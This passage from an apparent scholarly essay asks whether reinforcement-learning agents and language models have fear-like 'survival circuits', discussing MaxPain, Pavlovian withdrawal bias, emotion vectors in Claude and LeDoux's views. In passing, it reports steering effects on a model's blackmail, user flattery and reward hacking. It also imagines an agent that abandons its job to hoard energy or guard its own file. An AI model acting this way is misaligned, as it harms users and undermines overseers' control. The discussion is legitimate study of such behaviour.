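The better an agent avoids punishment, the less its punishment learner has to learn from. Wang and Uchibe therefore kept two stores of experience. For each experience, the program compared how strongly a punishment-seeking policy and a reward-seeking policy favoured the action, and used the comparison to choose a store for it. In simulation, a wheeled Turtlebot 3 robot navigating mazes by vision did better with two stores than with one.

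Unlike Lipton's danger predictor, MaxPain's punishment learner takes part in every choice. Disabling it should immediately make the agent less careful, and if the agent still pursued rewards, the damage would be selective. MaxPain is therefore a stronger candidate for having a survival circuit, if learned responses can qualify. It has no built-in reaction and learns from consequences which actions to avoid. Its stored values would keep it away from a pit that someone had filled in while the agent was elsewhere, so its avoidance is habitual by the devaluation test, even though an estimate of harm still helps control that avoidance.

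That combination is neither clearly a habit nor clearly threat evaluation. An overtrained rat may cross without evaluating the tone, whereas MaxPain predicts harm each time, though the prediction may be outdated. To find out whether such an agent still evaluates danger, a tester has to disable the punishment learner as well as devalue the harm.

### A built-in bias towards withdrawal

Mahajan and colleagues, in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, combine learned actions with an unlearned withdrawal response. An instrumental part learns the total value of each action, including rewards and punishments. A Pavlovian part learns how much punishment to expect in each place and favours withdrawal in proportion to that expectation. The weight ω sets how much the Pavlovian part counts, as in the pecking model by Dayan and colleagues, but here ω can change with experience.

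Suppose the instrumental part favours approach by 0.6 and the Pavlovian part favours withdrawal by 1. The overall tendency to approach is

(1 − ω) × 0.6 − ω × 1

At ω = 0.5 this is −0.2, so the agent tends to withdraw. At ω = 0.2 it is +0.28, and the agent tends to approach. The program adjusts ω using a running average of the size of its prediction errors, whether good or bad, so ω rises when outcomes have recently been surprising and falls as they become predictable.

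The first experiment compared fixed and flexible weights over 1,000 episodes in a grid with painful squares and one rewarding goal. A fixed ω of 0.5 caused less pain than 0.1, but the agent needed more steps. At 0.9, the agent did badly on both measures because it avoided the risk of pain so strongly that it wandered for a long time without reaching the goal. The flexible agent was almost as safe as the one with ω fixed at 0.5 and needed far fewer steps. Its ω settled at 0.42 rather than 0 because one move in ten still went wrong at random.

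In a T-shaped maze, the agent could take a small reward on the left or cross a painful patch to reach a larger one on the right. The larger reward was worth slightly more even after subtracting the pain, and a purely instrumental agent went to each side about equally often. The higher the fixed Pavlovian weight, the more often the agent chose the left and the less it learned about the value of the right. A separate fear response can thus put a soft limit on losses, but it also makes the agent miss some rewards that would have justified them. When pain counts only as a negative reward, a large enough reward can always outweigh it.

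Mahajan and colleagues also looked for flexible fear in 28 people. In virtual reality, a participant saw one of four kinds of jellyfish and had to touch it or pull back, and the wrong choice made a mild shock more likely. For two kinds, though, the choice did not affect the shock in the first half of the experiment. In the second half, the correct choice prevented it 80% of the time. Participants received 89 shocks on average in 240 trials, compared with the 120 expected by chance.

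Direct measures of the participants' choices and reaction times showed no significant Pavlovian bias. The evidence for a bias comes from model fitting, where a model with a flexible weight fit the data better than one with a fixed weight. But uncertainty only decreased during the experiment, so practice or the passing of time could explain some of the flexible model's better fit. A stricter test would make some predictable jellyfish unpredictable halfway through.

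Mahajan and colleagues concede that an instrumental learner with greater sensitivity to punishment might behave in a similar way, so it remains unclear which process is at work in people. In the program, however, the tester can check this by setting ω to 0. A trained agent should then lose its bias towards withdrawal but keep the avoidance that its instrumental part has learned.

| | Ordinary agent with negative reward | Intrinsic fear | MaxPain | Pavlovian fear bias |
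|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent stores danger | In one value for reward and harm together | In a separate danger predictor | In a separate worst-case value for each action | In a separate punishment value for each place |
| When that store affects behaviour | At every choice, mixed with reward | During learning | At every choice | At every choice |
| Built-in protective response | None | None | None | Withdrawal |
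| Likely effect of disabling the store after training | Loss of reward-seeking as well as avoidance | None at first | Less avoidance, but reward-seeking continues | Less withdrawal, but learned avoidance continues |

Of the four agents, only the one with the Pavlovian bias also meets the demand for an inborn reaction that influences learned action, provided that a designer can supply the inborn part. In the grid, Mahajan and colleagues trained the withdrawal responses beforehand and treated this training as a stand-in for evolution. But harm in their simulations is only a count of painful squares, which does not make the agent less able to continue. By contrast, a fall in Adventure Seeker ends the episode, and a hard enough blow could break the KUKA arm. The agent with the Pavlovian bias has the most complete defensive organisation of the four, but if harm must reduce an agent's ability to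 act, nothing in its simulations can harm it.

### Fear concepts in a language model

The designers of the fear modules in the systems so far specified what those modules should do. In a language model, researchers have to find out whether training has produced anything similar. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for internal representations of 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic.

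Researchers asked a language model to write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, such as "afraid", and recorded its internal activity as it processed them. They averaged the activity for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions to get an *emotion vector*, a pattern characteristic of that emotion. They also removed patterns common in neutral text. The "afraid" vector made words such as "panic" and "terror" more likely. It was also active when a user wrote that someone was breaking into their apartment and their phone was almost dead, although the message did not mention fear.

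Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the emotion vectors respond only to alarming words by keeping the wording almost constant and changing a number. In one message, a user reported taking Tylenol for back pain, and the dose ranged from safe to dangerous across versions. The activity of the vectors changed with the dose, so it must have depended partly on what the message meant.

To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities and used the answers to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. They then *steered* the model by adding an emotion vector to its internal activations while it processed half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points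 on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, if the model had been equally likely to choose either of two activities, steering on one of them would change its chance of being chosen from 50% to about 77% with the "blissful" vector, or to about 15% with the "hostile" one.

Steering shows that these representations influence choices rather than merely correlate with them. Sofroniew and colleagues report that they also affect how often the model blackmails, flatters users or exploits flaws in a task to earn reward. But stating a preference between two activities is not a defensive response. To link the "afraid" vector to defence, an experimenter would have to show that a threat activates it, that it then produces protective behaviour, and that suppressing it removes this behaviour while leaving other abilities intact.

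The break-in also threatens the user, not the model. All the emotional messages activated the "loving" vector too, which the researchers connect with the model's tendency to respond with empathy. The vectors also become active for characters in stories. Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs* describes emotion concepts as a compact vocabulary for situations, feelings and behaviour. Such a vocabulary would help the model predict text even if it had nothing to defend. A survival circuit has to pick out challenges to the system it belongs to. An experimenter could test this by keeping the danger the same and varying whether it threatens the user, a fictional character or the model's own continued operation.

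The state behind the behaviour also differs from an animal's. Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence that the model has an emotional state held in persistent neural activity. Its emotion vectors reflect whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, and can change from one word to the next. The model may still keep track of an emotion by looking back at earlier text. An interruption test would therefore need two versions, one that leaves the threat in the conversation and one that deletes it. If the behaviour resumed only when the threat was left in, it would depend on the earlier text rather than on a lasting internal state.

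### Reaction, habit, plan or role

Suppose a language model controls an agent in a simulated world, where the agent uses energy and stops if it runs out. When it is warned that a storm will drain its energy, it hoards supplies and abandons its job. This behavior might be a built-in reaction to threats, a habit from training, or a plan to keep going. Sofroniew and colleagues compare an AI assistant to a character that the model writes using what it has learned about people. The agent might also hoard because a frightened character would, a possibility that hardly arises with rats.

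| Change to the simulation | Built-in reaction | Habit | Plan | Playing a character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first warning of a new kind of danger | No hoarding, unless the warning contains an existing trigger | No hoarding, because nothing has trained it | Hoarding, if the agent can work out the danger | Hoarding, if a person would |
| Running out of energy becomes harmless | Hoarding continues | Hoarding continues | Hoarding stops | Hoarding probably stops, as a person's would |
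| Poison gas, which cannot affect the agent | No protection, unless gas is a trigger | No protection, unless it was trained | No protection | Self-protection, if the character is human |

A sensible character stops worrying when the danger has gone, just as a planner does, so devaluation alone would not show whether an agent is planning or playing a role. The gas would be a better test, since only an agent that behaved like a human would take precautions against it. The opposite test uses a danger that humans don't face, such as losing a file that the agent needs in order to run. An agent that guarded the file because it had worked out the consequences would be planning, at least in that case.

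Sofroniew and colleagues did not design their preference experiment to distinguish these possibilities, since the model chose an activity without experiencing its outcome. To identify a habit, an experimenter needs a known history of reinforcement, including what the model did and what followed. Without that history, persistent self-protection could equally come from instructions in the conversation or patterns in human text.

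Explicit planning is easier to establish when a designer has built it in. For example, the agent in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* avoids threats in a goal-directed way by design, as long as its viability scores determine its actions. Whether it has a survival circuit then depends on whether a threat to its health interrupts its other goals.

### What LeDoux and others have said about machines

In an interview for the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2025), LeDoux divides human existence into biological, neurobiological, cognitive and conscious realms. Reflexes, fixed patterns and habits belong to the neurobiological realm, which depends on a nervous system. Goal-directed actions belong to the cognitive realm if they are unconscious and to the conscious realm if they are conscious. LeDoux calls all four realms "deep down, biological" and says that only animals evolved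 a nervous system.

A strict reading of LeDoux's four realms would exclude every system described here, since none of them is alive. But in the interview he is explaining how humans came to be as they are, and he does not discuss machines. His 2012 definition identifies survival circuits by function, which very different bodies can share. By that definition, a robot with the right organisation would have a survival circuit, even if it had no place in the four realms.

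In the earlier interview *Exploring the four realms of existence* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2023), LeDoux adds that each realm makes the one above it possible and helps the one below it to survive. Language models fit this order badly because they have internal representations that help to control what they do, which is LeDoux's mark of the cognitive realm, but no living body for those representations to protect. Kuehn and Haddadin's robot arm has a body that can break and automatic responses that protect it, but no sign of cognition.

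When LeDoux discusses AI, he focuses on consciousness. In *Consciousness beyond the human case* (LeDoux, Birch and colleagues), he and the philosopher Jonathan Birch asked ten experts, including Nathaniel Daw, about AI and consciousness. In *Brain Explorer Rethinks Consciousness*, LeDoux lists AI, animals and fetuses as areas where problems in consciousness research are holding back progress, referring to a 2026 paper he wrote with Hakwan Lau and two others. In AlphaGalileo's *Can AI Really Be Conscious?* (2026), Lau argues that scientific claims need especially rigorous foundations if they will influence the ethics of AI.

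We can't tell from this whether LeDoux would accept a survival circuit in a machine. Accepting one would not commit him to machine feelings, because he has always distinguished survival circuits from conscious fear. The engineers mostly make a similar distinction. Sofroniew and colleagues speak of "functional emotions" and stress that these do not imply subjective experience. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?* suggests that studying why Claude displays something like emotion may still help explain what emotions do for people.

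In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and that computation alone may not be enough for it. He considers conscious AI unlikely on the current path but more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things. Seth's argument does not show that survival circuits also require life, because LeDoux attributes detecting a threat and organising a response to animals without first asking whether they are conscious. Someone could make a parallel argument about survival circuits on the grounds that only a living thing can survive or die.
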